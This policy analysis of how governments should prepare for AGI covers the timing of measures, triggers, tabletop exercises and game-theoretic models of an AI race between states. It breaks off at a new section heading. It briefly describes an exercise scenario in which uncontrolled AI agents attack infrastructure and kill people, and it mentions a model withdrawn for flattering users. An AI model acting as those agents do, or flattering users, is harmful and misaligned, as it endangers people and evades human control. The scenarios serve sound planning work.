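A government can make the argument less open-ended by putting numbers on one measure at a time. Suppose it can start a measure now or in three years, and the measure works as soon as it starts. Waiting then matters only if AGI arrives during the delay. If the chance of arrival is *a* in each year, then

chance of arrival during the delay = 1 − (1 − *a*)³.

With a yearly chance of 5 percent, this comes to 14 percent. With a yearly chance of 0.5 percent, it is 1.5 percent. The expected gain from starting now is this chance multiplied by the loss from being unprepared and by the share of the loss that the measure would remove. If the loss is 50 and starting early costs an extra 1, the results are:

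| Yearly chance of AGI | Chance during the delay | Gain if the measure removes the whole loss | Gain if it removes a tenth | Extra cost of starting now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 7.1 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 0.5% | 1.5% | 0.75 | 0.075 | 1 |

If the chance of AGI arriving is 5 percent a year, the measure is worth starting now only if it would remove at least 14 percent of the loss. If the chance is 0.5 percent, the government should wait even if the measure is fully effective. The measure's effectiveness therefore matters about as much as the arrival date.

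Real forecasts give less extreme results. The Metaculus median of late 2030 implies roughly a 40 percent chance of AGI in the next three years, so a measure would need to remove only 5 percent of the loss to be worth starting. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gives about a 20 percent chance by 2039. If that chance is spread evenly over the years, about 5 percent falls in the next three, and the measure would need to remove 40 percent of the loss. People whose median dates are more than twenty years apart could therefore agree to start a measure that removes half.

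That agreement depends on the invented loss of 50. The panel also probably thinks AGI is less likely in the next three years than in later ones. If the panel puts the chance for those years at 2.5 percent instead of 5, the measure would have to remove 80 percent of the loss.

Most measures also take time to work. If one takes seven years, starting now instead of in three years helps only if AGI arrives between year seven and year ten. If the chance of AGI is 5 percent a year, there is a 30 percent chance that it arrives before year seven, too early for the measure to help either way. This reduces the gain from starting now from 7.1 to 5.0. At 30 percent a year, the gain falls from 33 to 2.7. So very short timelines are a good reason to look for faster measures but only a weak reason to hurry into slow ones.

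A ministry can often test whether a measure works, even though it can't test a forecast of AGI. For example, it can hire people to attack a hospital's network before and after a security upgrade. It would have to repeat the test as AI improves.

### Measures that suit any date and measures that don't

A robust measure is worth having whether AGI arrives early, late or never. Sarma and colleagues count among these measures technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems and track their progress, and forums for international coordination. These should remain useful even if AI changes, because they don't depend on one technical design. Jackson similarly argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) that resilience and risk management belong at the core of a competitive AI strategy.

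A timeline-contingent measure makes sense only if AGI arrives within a certain period. Strict safety requirements that take effect immediately assume that AGI is near, while a wait-and-see policy on jobs assumes that it isn't. Ordering a new weapon that takes twelve years to deliver also assumes that AGI will arrive late, although defence ministries seldom state that assumption.

The Canadian workshop tried to sort policies along these lines. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, held it in Ottawa on 26 March 2025 with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister. About 30 people attended, including intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. They discussed five scenarios for 2030:

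- AI has stalled at roughly its current level, but people use it much more.
- AI is very capable and seems to be one breakthrough away from AGI.
- Two or more companies or states control superintelligent AI.
- Only one company or state controls it.
- Nobody controls it.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota chose these scenarios from 30 combinations of how fast AI improves, whether people can control it and how many developers lead the field. They favoured extreme scenarios because governments tend to neglect them, so the selection is not evidence of which are likely. They also left out scenarios in which AGI stays near human level for several years, because they expected it to become superintelligence almost at once. A government that doubts this would have to analyse that case itself.

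The group that discussed a stall in AI progress still expected great changes. One participant said that adoption alone would "entirely change the national security landscape". This supports robust measures, because many of them would then be useful even if AGI never came. Another participant compared preparing for superintelligence to building wheelchair ramps, which also help people with prams.

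The workshop report divides policies into "no regrets" actions, which help in most scenarios, and "necessary bets", which matter mainly in one. These examples combine its lists with measures from elsewhere:

| | Civilian | Military |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | Detect new pathogens sooner, repair weak computer systems | Keep backup communications, practise working without AI |
| Worthwhile mainly if AGI is near | Build a system to distribute income after extreme job losses | Agree emergency plans with rivals for a sudden jump in AI |
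| Worthwhile mainly if AGI is far off | Wait for job losses before expanding retraining | Order a weapon that takes twelve years |

Some measures are hard to classify. For example, the workshop report includes limits on AI in key military decisions on both of its lists. Such limits would make accidents less likely no matter when AGI arrives, but a state might react more slowly than its enemy if it alone adopted them.

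Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend starting on both lists as soon as possible because they consider the cost "relatively modest" compared with the risks, though they don't estimate it. Some of the measures also conflict. If AI stalls, they want governments to remove regulatory obstacles to speed up adoption. If AI gets close to AGI, they want international limits on adoption in some areas. A state can't fully pursue both at once, but it can draft a law or negotiate the text of an agreement without bringing it into force. That costs far less than carrying out the policy and saves time later.

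### If AGI is two, seven or twenty years away

Counting from the end of 2026, a government might plan for AGI at the end of 2028, 2033 or 2046. The lead times of past projects suggest plans like these:

| Part of the plan | AGI in two years | AGI in seven years | AGI in twenty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed forces | Rehearse for crises and add backup communications | Buy weapons whose technology is ready | Design new weapons around what AI may make possible |
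| Computer security | Fix known weaknesses and isolate the most critical systems | Replace old systems in hospitals and utilities | Improve security as old systems wear out |
| Jobs and welfare | Prepare emergency pay through existing payrolls | Expand retraining and reform taxes | Watch the labour market and adjust |
| Rules for AI companies | Require incident reports and give ministers emergency powers | Pass testing and security laws, with dates for revising them | Keep rules narrow until the technology is clearer |

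The two-year plan relies almost entirely on equipment and institutions that the state already has. A government that followed only this plan would cancel most new weapons, and would regret that if AGI hadn't arrived by 2040. The seven-year plan leaves little time to build, so work on a data centre that takes six years would have to start by the end of 2027. In the twenty-year plan, a weapon ordered now could serve for seven or eight years before AGI arrived.

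Planning for the average date would be a mistake. A nine-year project would finish just before the average of two, seven and twenty years, which is almost ten, but it would be late in two of the three cases. It is better to do the cheap two-year work regardless of the forecasts, and to start a seven-year project if it passes the delay test. The state can also keep its longer programmes if it can change them as it learns more.

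### Triggers

A trigger is an observable event, agreed in advance, that prompts a change of policy. Triggers let a government postpone an expensive measure without first settling when AGI will arrive. Sarma and colleagues propose revising plans that assume long timelines if AI either completes several-week software projects on its own or substantially automates more than 50 percent of AI research.

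AI had come close to meeting the software trigger by late 2026. At the pace METR measured in November, leading models would go from week-long tasks to two-week tasks by about March 2027. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was a much larger project, but a mathematician guided the work. AI has therefore probably not met the trigger for ordinary software projects, though a government that read "on its own" loosely could decide otherwise.

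This trigger would have been difficult to measure when Sarma and colleagues proposed it in early 2026. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind its original time horizons had taken people eight hours or less. Thresholds also go out of date quickly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a METR researcher describes forecasts made on 14 January that seemed much too conservative a month later. As of January, the best model METR had measured could do five-hour software tasks about half the time. By November, that length had risen to around a week, though METR was using a new set of tasks.

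Whether AI has met the research trigger depends on how one counts. Google's figures suggest more than 50 percent if one counts all AI-written code, but only about 12 percent if one counts code changes made without human help. The head of Google DeepMind credits recent progress to self-improvement, which The News International describes as AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors. This doesn't settle whether the trigger has been met, because AI can help with these tasks without automating them.

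METR's assessment of Anthropic doesn't answer the question either. Because the company withheld much of the evidence, a government relying on public information might not learn that AI had passed 50 percent there. Sarma and colleagues want laboratories to keep standardized records of automation that they could later share with regulators.

Neither trigger has clearly been met. But a government that adopted them in early 2026 should already be reviewing its plans, because the triggers were meant to give warning before long timelines became untenable.

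Sarma and colleagues caution against treating such indicators as "trip wires" that set off automatic responses. AI has already passed professional examinations and beaten benchmarks that were expected to last for years, and no single achievement changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, and people argue about what they mean when AI reaches them. But a trigger that only starts a discussion is easy to ignore. A trigger would be more useful if the government also decided who measures the indicator, how soon ministers must respond and which options officials will have ready.

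Governments can more easily use triggers they measure themselves. For instance, a state could agree to isolate its most critical systems once any model breaks into a particular well-defended test network without help. Britain's AI Security Institute already runs tests like this, so ministers wouldn't have to rely on a company's account.

A trigger must also leave enough time to act. Suppose a measure needs three years for design and permits, then four for construction. If AGI arrives five years after the trigger, a state that has done nothing beforehand will finish two years late, while one that has already completed the design and permits will finish a year early. Since design usually costs much less than construction, the state can save three years without paying for most of the project up front.

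### How officials respond in exercises

RAND has been testing how people would make these decisions in a crisis. Girven, a RAND researcher, writes that RAND ran 52 of its "Day After AGI" exercises in about a year, using nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of players' time. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts the number of exercises in the hundreds. The players include people who might face such a crisis. In May, RAND and Sunnylands, a retreat centre in California, held a gathering of officials from six federal agencies and leaders of AI laboratories that included a "cyber surprise" exercise (Sunnylands, 2026).

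*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which ten to sixteen people spend two hours playing senior members of the US National Security Council. They face a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future and advise the president on how to respond. The crisis then changes, usually for the worse, and they must advise the president again.

In the scenario that Smith and colleagues describe, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and power and water systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. Over four runs, the players' advice depended on whom they blamed. They wanted to prepare for conflict around Taiwan if China was responsible, but wanted China's help to lock down networks if a rogue AI was. They recognised that doing both would be very difficult.

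Some responses made sense whoever was to blame, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. But the players thought the United States had neither a plan for finding and shutting down infected systems nor the means to carry one out.

Beliefs about the date mattered more in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), which reports six runs of one scenario. Players first learned that China was starting a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. An American company then claimed to have built AGI already and asked for government support. Players' advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on how they defined AGI. Those who thought the first to get AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing normal government procedures.

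*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises, with 119 participants, about an AI-generated virus that escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. The participants' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. The Canadian workshop also classed better detection of new pathogens as a "no regrets" measure.

The clearest evidence about triggers comes from exercises that Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran in Germany, the Netherlands and France, described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*. In each exercise, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, for cyberattacks. In the second half, an equally capable model with few safeguards became freely available, and the government lost the influence it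 had through FlowGPT's developer.

Officials had no agreed thresholds for calling the attacks a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also had no general assessment of which systems were exposed, and had to rely on the developer's account of its own model's risks. A state could begin work on all these problems well before AGI, and writing down a threshold might take only months.

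The exercises can't show how likely any of these crises is, because every scenario begins with a crisis. People who have just worked through a fictional disaster may also be unusually keen on preparation. In the four runs about rogue AI agents, only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND or other organisations. RAND also didn't compare groups that had agreed thresholds with groups that hadn't, so the European result is a reasonable inference from three sessions and doesn't prove that thresholds work.

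Smith and colleagues expect American policy on AGI to develop mainly through crises, because AGI's effects are too uncertain for governments to legislate for in advance. If they are right, written plans and regular rehearsals are among the best uses of a short preparation window. They are cheap, and a government can finish them even if AGI is only two years away.

### Forecasts that change the date

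Publishing a forecast of AGI can change when AGI arrives. A forecast of early AGI may speed up development by attracting money and researchers, or slow it down by frightening governments into regulating it. A forecast of late AGI may reduce investment or make governments complacent about safety.

Sarma and colleagues compare this with Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a steady rate. The semiconductor industry built its technology roadmaps around the trend, and companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't match it. Gordon Moore called the law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". The shared forecast also helped firms and governments plan research and investment together.

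The comparison is limited because chip companies knew fairly well what they had to build next, whereas nobody knows exactly what AGI requires. If AGI depends on an idea that nobody has had yet, money can't bring it forward much. Sarma and colleagues also don't measure how much forecasts have affected AI development so far.

A government that justifies its preparations by announcing that AGI is near could attract investment that brings AGI sooner, and even a modest effect could undo much of the benefit of starting early. Suppose a government begins a five-year programme when the yearly chance of AGI is 5 percent. The chance that AGI arrives before the programme is ready is 23 percent. If the announcement draws enough investment to raise the yearly chance to 7 percent, the chance of being late rises to 30 percent, about the same as if the government had started two years later without the announcement.

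Secrecy isn't a good answer, because companies, hospitals and voters need to know what they are preparing for. A government can instead justify robust measures by their present benefits, such as fewer successful cyberattacks, without announcing that a race is about to be won. Sarma and colleagues also recommend conditional forecasts, which estimate how AGI's arrival date would change under different policies. These could show a government whether a programme meant to prepare for AGI would also make it arrive sooner.

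## The costs and benefits of competition, before and after AGI

A government that prepares for AGI also has to decide how hard to compete for it. States already compete over ordinary AI, and a state that falls behind can usually catch up. But AGI might make a lead permanent, and a race for it might harm the winner as well as the loser.

### Competing over ordinary AI

A state gains from ordinary AI by using it at home and selling it abroad, and it can gain a lot without having the best model. Luong (2026) explains in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US commission on relations with China, that most Chinese laboratories publish their models' code and weights and charge far less than foreign competitors for their best products. This helps them win users abroad. As more people use and modify the models, the laboratories can improve them, which attracts more users. By March 2026, developers had published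 over 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

The most obvious cost is money. Chan reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in 2026. In China, according to MERICS's *China's next five-year bet*, local governments short of cash are joining the AI push while many AI companies struggle to make a profit.

Competition also tempts companies to cut corners on safety. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, wrote in 2025 that outside testers were getting a few days to a few weeks with new models. Two years earlier, companies had sometimes held a model back for months. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had safety policies that let them relax their safeguards if competitors did so.

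States and companies can repair most of this damage. OpenAI, for example, withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered users too much. A country that adopts AI late can also recover. Suppose AI adds half a percentage point a year to growth, and one country starts using it three years after another. Its economy ends up about 1.5 percent smaller than it would have been, and the gap stays that size if both countries then grow at the same rate. That is a lot of money, but the country can still trade, defend itself and copy what worked elsewhere.

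Models with public weights are one exception. Nobody can recall them, so if criminals find a use for one, they can keep using it.

### What AGI could change

AGI might make winning a competition between states much more valuable. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, assumes that the second state to get AGI receives almost nothing and loses its independence. This assumption is too strong for a state with nuclear weapons if Fearon is right that AGI won't overcome nuclear deterrence. It is more plausible for a small state without nuclear-armed allies.

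A large lead can be temporary. If AGI makes research ten times as fast, a six-month lead is worth five years of work at the old pace. But a rival that gets AGI six months later can do the same five years of work in the following six months. The lead lasts only if the winner uses those first six months to stop its rival from catching up, or if progress keeps accelerating so that a six-month lead is worth more and more.

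A failed AGI project might also harm everybody, including states that took no part in the race. There are precedents in biology. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, point out that the influenza epidemic of 1977–78 probably began in a research laboratory.

Rivals may know less about each other than they did in earlier arms races. Spies can count missiles, but the political scientist Sarah Kreps notes that progress in AI is mostly hidden in data, code and private computer clusters. A company could have AGI for months before a foreign government found out.

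### A worked game

A small game shows how the prize and the risk of disaster interact. Two states each choose whether to race for AGI or hold back, which means developing AI slowly enough to test it properly. If one state races alone, it gains *V* and its rival loses *V*. If both race, each is equally likely to win or lose, so the gains and losses cancel out on average. Racing may also cause a disaster that costs each state *D*. The chance of disaster is *d* if both race and *e* if only one does. A state can then expect these results:

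| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 0 | −*V* − *eD* |
| **State races** | *V* − *eD* | −*dD* |

If the rival holds back, racing is better when

*V* > *eD*.

If the rival races, racing is better when

*V* > (*d* − *e*)*D*.

A state whose rival is racing already faces the risk *e* whatever it does, so the second condition depends on the difference between *d* and *e*, which is the extra danger from joining the race.

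Suppose *V* is 10 and *D* is 100, so a disaster is ten times as bad as losing the race. Three sets of beliefs about the chance of disaster produce three different games:

| Chance if both race (*d*) | Chance if one races (*e*) | Race alone | Both hold back | Hold back alone | Both race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 5% | 5 | 0 | −15 | −12 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% | 5% | 5 | 0 | −15 | −20 | Chicken |
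| 20% | 15% | −5 | 0 | −25 | −20 | Mutual assurance |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both race and expect to lose 12, although they would lose nothing if both held back. Promises don't help much, because each state would gain 5 by breaking its promise if the other kept its own.

Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. Each state wants to race if its rival holds back, but if the rival races, it would rather hold back and lose (−15) than race too (−20). A state can therefore gain by convincing its rival that it will race no matter what, for example by spending money it can't get back. If both states do this, they both get −20, the worst result in the game.

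In the mutual assurance game, neither state wants to race alone, because the danger outweighs the prize. But a state that expects its rival to race will race too, since it would rather lose 20 than 25. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to hold back too.

A small change in beliefs can change the best policy. With *V* at 10 and *D* at 100, the best policy depends on whether *e* and *d* − *e* are above or below 10 percent. If a government puts *d* at 15 percent and *e* at 9, it is in a prisoner's dilemma and should race unless it can get an enforceable agreement. If its advisers raise *e* to 11 percent, it is in a mutual assurance game and should hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least 86 percent likely to hold back too. Nobody can measure the chance of an AI disaster precisely enough to tell 9 percent from 11.

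The two governments may also disagree about *e*. If one estimates it at 9 percent and the other at 11 percent, the first will race whatever the second does. The second, knowing this, will race as well, so the less worried government determines the outcome.

Now suppose a disaster means a loss of only 10, no worse than losing the race. All three sets of probabilities then give a milder prisoner's dilemma. Each state expects to lose 1.2 or 2 if both race, but 10.5 or more if it holds back alone. No change in the probabilities could make holding back the better choice, because the loss from even a certain disaster would be no greater than the value of the prize.

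Competition over ordinary AI is usually closer to this case. A state that competes will waste some money and skip some precautions, but it would lose more by dropping out. The comparison also helps explain why people arguing about AGI can miss the source of their disagreement. Two advisers can agree that a race has a 15 percent chance of ending in disaster and still recommend opposite policies, because one thinks a disaster would be about as bad as losing to a rival and the other thinks it would be far worse.

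### RAND's prisoner's dilemma study

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, use a similar game to study competition between countries such as the United States and China. Exactly one country gets AGI first. It receives *A*, and the other receives a benefit *B* from adopting the technology later. If one country accelerates and the other is cautious, the cautious one still has a chance *x* of being first, but *x* is less than half. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the added danger. They are in a prisoner's dilemma when

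(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The left side is what a country expects to gain by accelerating while its rival is cautious. If *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.2, that gain is 0.3 × 80 = 24. With a shared cost of 10, both countries accelerate. If the shared cost is 40, both can be cautious and neither will want to change. But if both are already accelerating, neither will want to stop alone, so the higher cost makes cooperation possible but not certain.

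The study doesn't estimate any of these quantities, so it can't show which game the United States and China are playing. It also assumes that one accelerating country creates the whole danger. This makes *d* equal *e* in the worked game and rules out chicken, because a country already exposed to the full risk has no reason to give way. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that countries might choose differently if a second country's acceleration added to the danger.

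A longer version of the game repeats until AGI arrives. In each round, the countries choose whether to accelerate, and they earn something from ordinary AI. Each can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates even once. The threat works best when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, because the country that accelerates first then has many years of cooperation to lose.

In the example with a shared cost of 10, suppose each round lasts a year. Each country earns 2 more a year when both are cautious than when both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone earns 5 more. If AGI has a 5 percent chance of arriving each year, a country that cheats gains about 6 and loses 48. If the chance is 50 percent, it gains 14.5 and loses only 12. The same two countries could therefore cooperate if they expected AGI in twenty years but not if they expected it in two. Believing that timelines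 are short can make a race more likely even if nobody changes their mind about the danger or the prize.

The threat also depends on each country being able to see when the other accelerates. Abraham and colleagues therefore emphasize ways to verify what a rival is doing.

### Whether a worse disaster deters anyone

Tan reaches a much bleaker conclusion by studying a race that has already begun. Each state expects its rival to deploy AGI and has to decide whether to do so first. A disaster would harm both states equally whoever caused it, so the possible harm doesn't affect the decision. The state then deploys even if it expects to lose by doing so. Tan calls the range of conditions in which this happens the "suicide region", which grows as the possible disaster gets worse. Tan also expects that smaller accidents wouldn't stop the race, since the winner would still take everything.

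The worked game gives the same result when *d* equals *e*. Suppose both are 20 percent and *D* is 1,000. A state whose rival is racing expects to lose 210 if it holds back and 200 if it races. Raising *D* to a million leaves the difference at 10. Tan's result is compatible with the RAND study, in which states may still avoid starting a race. The prospect of a severe disaster can deter states from starting a race even if it doesn't affect their choices once they are in one.

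However, the cancellation is exact only if the second racer adds no danger. Suppose joining the race raises the chance of disaster from 20 percent to 22 percent. With *D* at 1,000, a state expects to lose 220 by racing and 210 by holding back, so it should hold back. The worse the disaster, the less extra danger it takes to change the decision. A second racer probably does add some danger, because a leader with a close rival has less time to test its AI. Tan is right that the size of a disaster doesn't automatically deter states, but a government shouldn't ignore the risk just because its rival is already racing.

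*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, uses a series of games to model competition between the United States and China. In the first, both economies grow fastest if the two states cooperate, but each state does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does. Root then adds wonder weapons, repeated rounds and the possibility of a preemptive strike, and each addition makes the competition more dangerous. Root also models dangers that build up over time and threaten both states, such as misuse of AI or its spread to other groups, and says these could create the conditions for cooperation.

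The two RAND papers differ on the effect of repeated rounds, which can support cooperation in one paper and add to instability in the other. One possible reason is that the actions states can take between rounds differ between the papers. A state that can only speed up or slow down has some reason to be patient, but one that can cripple its rival's programme, or fears that its rival will cripple its own, may not want to wait for another round.

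### Leaders and followers

The games so far mostly treat the two states as equals. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) give one state a lead in developing superintelligence. They assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe and that a complete pause removes the risk. Both states are likely to race when they are nearly level. A state that is well ahead may prefer to pause and make its AI safe, but this gives the follower a chance to overtake it. If the follower isn't worried enough about a catastrophe, it will race while the leader pauses.

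*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of risky technology races, is more optimistic about followers. It finds that when two states are only moderately hostile, or the follower isn't very capable, the follower avoids using a risky technology until it has caught up. A leader that wants to slow down therefore has to judge both how far behind its rival is and how much that rival fears defeat.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, both states pause if a catastrophe looks severe enough. They are also more willing to pause if winning brings less advantage, or if they are unsure that superintelligence is possible. The researchers think a pause is becoming more likely because people increasingly see uncontrolled AI as dangerous. They cite expert statements and a poll in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until someone could show it was safe.

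That is weak evidence about what governments will do, since voters don't choose whether a state races and American polls don't help predict Beijing's decisions. Two of the researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which organised a call to prohibit superintelligence. The 15 percent figure comes from surveys about AI's dangers in general, and racing might add more or less risk than that.

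### Knowing how close the rival is

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that knowing more about each other does not always make states behave more safely. In its model, each team has a random level of capability and then chooses how careful to be, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the AI, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus that team's safety level.

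When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader can afford only as much safety as its lead allows:

leader's safety = lead / enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

Enmity is 0 if a team doesn't care who wins, and 1 if it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. With an enmity of 1, a team that leads by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster. A team that leads by 1 or more takes every precaution.

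The formulas give these average chances of disaster for two teams:

| Greatest possible capability | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak takes risks to make up for it, and a leader that knows its rival is close drops precautions to stay in front. A team that doesn't know even its own capability has less reason to do either. But Armstrong and colleagues also found that when teams are less hostile and capability matters less, they can be safer knowing about each other than knowing only about themselves, as in the second row. By 2026 the leading laboratories have a fair idea of their own abilities, so the comparison between the last two columns matters most.

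Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for luck, which makes openness look better. Rivals still compete less when they learn that they are far apart, and cut back on safety when they learn that they are close. But Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information is safer overall than private information unless small leads usually decide the race.

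A small lead is more likely to be decisive when everybody knows how to build the technology and only has to do it faster. Openness about who is ahead could therefore be dangerous if AGI needs little more than larger versions of current models. If it needs an idea that nobody has had yet, luck will matter more and openness should help. The technical dispute over whether language models lack something essential is thus relevant to how much states should reveal about their progress, as well as to when AGI will arrive.

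The Manhattan Project shows the danger of knowing too little about a rival. The United States rushed to build an atomic bomb partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got. After the war, Albert Einstein said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail. Better intelligence might have slowed the race, because Germany was far behind, but it would have sped the race up if Germany had been close.

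### Kreps and Brundage on speed

Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period before AGI when governments don't know what their rivals can do or intend to do. A state that can't tell whether a rival's project is defensive will assume the worst and respond in kind, and it may decide to attack before it falls further behind. Kreps argues that faster development could be safer if rivals can watch each other's progress, for example through published tests and estimates of computing power. AGI might then help governments avoid misreading each other and foresee how a crisis would escalate.

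Brundage thinks speed is the danger, because companies and states that hurry have less time to make their AI safe and protect it from theft. Once armed forces rely on AI, automated systems could also escalate a fight before any human understood what was happening. The Cold War became fairly stable only after rivals spent years developing ideas about deterrence and ways to talk to each other. Brundage fears that AI could change the military situation within weeks or months, leaving rivals no time to do the same.

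Kreps and Brundage would have to settle how much hurrying raises the yearly risk of war. In a rough calculation, if each ambiguous year carries a 2 percent chance of war, the total risk is 33 percent over 20 years but only 10 percent over five. If hurrying raises the yearly risk to 8 percent, five years are about as dangerous as 20 slower ones. On these numbers, Kreps is right if hurrying multiplies the yearly risk by less than about four, and Brundage is right otherwise. The calculation leaves out everything that might go wrong after AGI arrives, and this omission favours Kreps.

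Kreps's historical example also weakens her argument. She attributes the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962 to deep uncertainty, but they all happened after the atomic bomb arrived. Governments went on misjudging each other for years, so AGI's arrival might not end the ambiguity either.

Kreps's argument also depends on speed and openness going together, and so far they haven't, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's report show. Brundage therefore has the stronger argument about the race as companies are running it now. Kreps's point about ambiguity still matters, because a state that slows down in secret doesn't reassure anyone.

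The two also had different dates in mind when they wrote in 2025. Kreps expected full AGI in 15 to 30 years. Brundage expected computers to do almost all valuable computer-based work better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. A pace that Kreps would call fast might therefore seem slow to Brundage.

### Several races at once

In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, and Jim Mitre argue that the idea of a single race to AGI is dangerously incomplete. They count at least five races between the United States and China. Four are races to innovate, to bring AI into national security organisations, to bring it into the economy while managing the disruption, and to shape the technology that the rest of the world uses. The fifth is a race to the bottom.

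These races have different rewards. If Chinese hospitals use AI well, American patients lose nothing and may benefit from what the hospitals learn. A country that comes second in adoption still gets most of the gains. The race to innovate is the most likely to resemble the worked game with a large prize and a large disaster, and a policy that suits it may do badly in the other races. For example, selling advanced chips abroad helps a country shape the world's technology but may help its rivals innovate. Careful testing may slow a laboratory, but it could help a company sell its AI to hospitals and armies that need it to be reliable.

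Critics of the race metaphor also object that there is no finish line. Lawfare contrasts AI with the space race, which clearly ended when astronauts planted a flag on the Moon, and argues that earlier arms races between superpowers had no such moment. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* likewise recommends preparing for a marathon of adoption instead of a sprint. But if AGI arrives suddenly and brings a lasting advantage, the first state to get it might win even without a finish line that everybody recognises.

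### Whether the United States and China are racing for AGI

American companies are trying to build AGI, and they are spending far more than their Chinese rivals. Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, while Alibaba plans to invest just over $53 billion in AI over three years. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, American spending on AI computing infrastructure may pass $2.8 trillion by 2029.

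The American government's aims are less clear. Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race* quotes an executive order about sustaining America's "global AI dominance", and notes that David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, justified exporting advanced chips to the Gulf by the need to win the race. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell its second most powerful AI chip to approved customers in China. A government that expected AGI to decide the contest within a few years would probably not sell its rival the chips to build it. These policies make more sense if the aim is to have the world run on American technology.

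Some of the talk about an AI race comes from people who gain from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that America "must win the AI war". The claim may still be true, but officials should look for evidence from other sources.

The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) argues that Beijing's strategy puts long-term development first. Henry and Shattuck report in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics* that participants at an October 2025 conference took a similar view, calling the AGI race "ill-defined", with shifting measures and no clear idea of victory. The participants thought the United States led in frontier models but China was ahead in adopting AI, partly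 because more of the Chinese public trusts it. But Singer (2025), in *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy*, predicts that China's 2030 plan for AI adoption will fail.

Evidence is also growing that China wants AGI. The Jamestown Foundation (2025), an American research institute, argues that Beijing treats frontier breakthroughs and wide adoption as two parts of one strategy. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a plan to reach superintelligence, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also talks about AGI.

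The Chinese term for AGI in official plans has also become harder to read as meaning only general-purpose AI. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* points out that the Five-Year Plan of March 2026 lists AGI separately from general-purpose large models, so the term now seems to mean something more ambitious.

China appears to be pursuing AGI as one goal among several, and there is no public evidence of a crash programme to get it first. American companies are racing, mostly against each other, and their government wants them to stay ahead of China. This is real competition, but it is less intense than a race in which both states put beating the other to AGI above almost every other goal.

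A government that wrongly believes its rival will race can start a race. In the mutual assurance game, a government that thinks its rival is 60 percent likely to race should race too, even if the rival was planning to hold back. The rival then has good reason to race as well. Chinese officials also have to judge whether Washington could hold back if it wanted to. The American government doesn't run the laboratories, so it would need a way to make its companies slow down before it could credibly promise restraint.

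## Strategies for rival states on the way to AGI

A state that can't be sure its rival will hold back can race, threaten to sabotage its rival's AI, make itself hard to hurt, negotiate a slowdown, or join the other leading states in setting rules for military AI. Some of these strategies work well together, while others interfere with each other. They also take different amounts of time to set up, so a strategy that would work if AGI arrives in 2033 may not be ready in time if it arrives in 2028.

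### Racing to keep a lead

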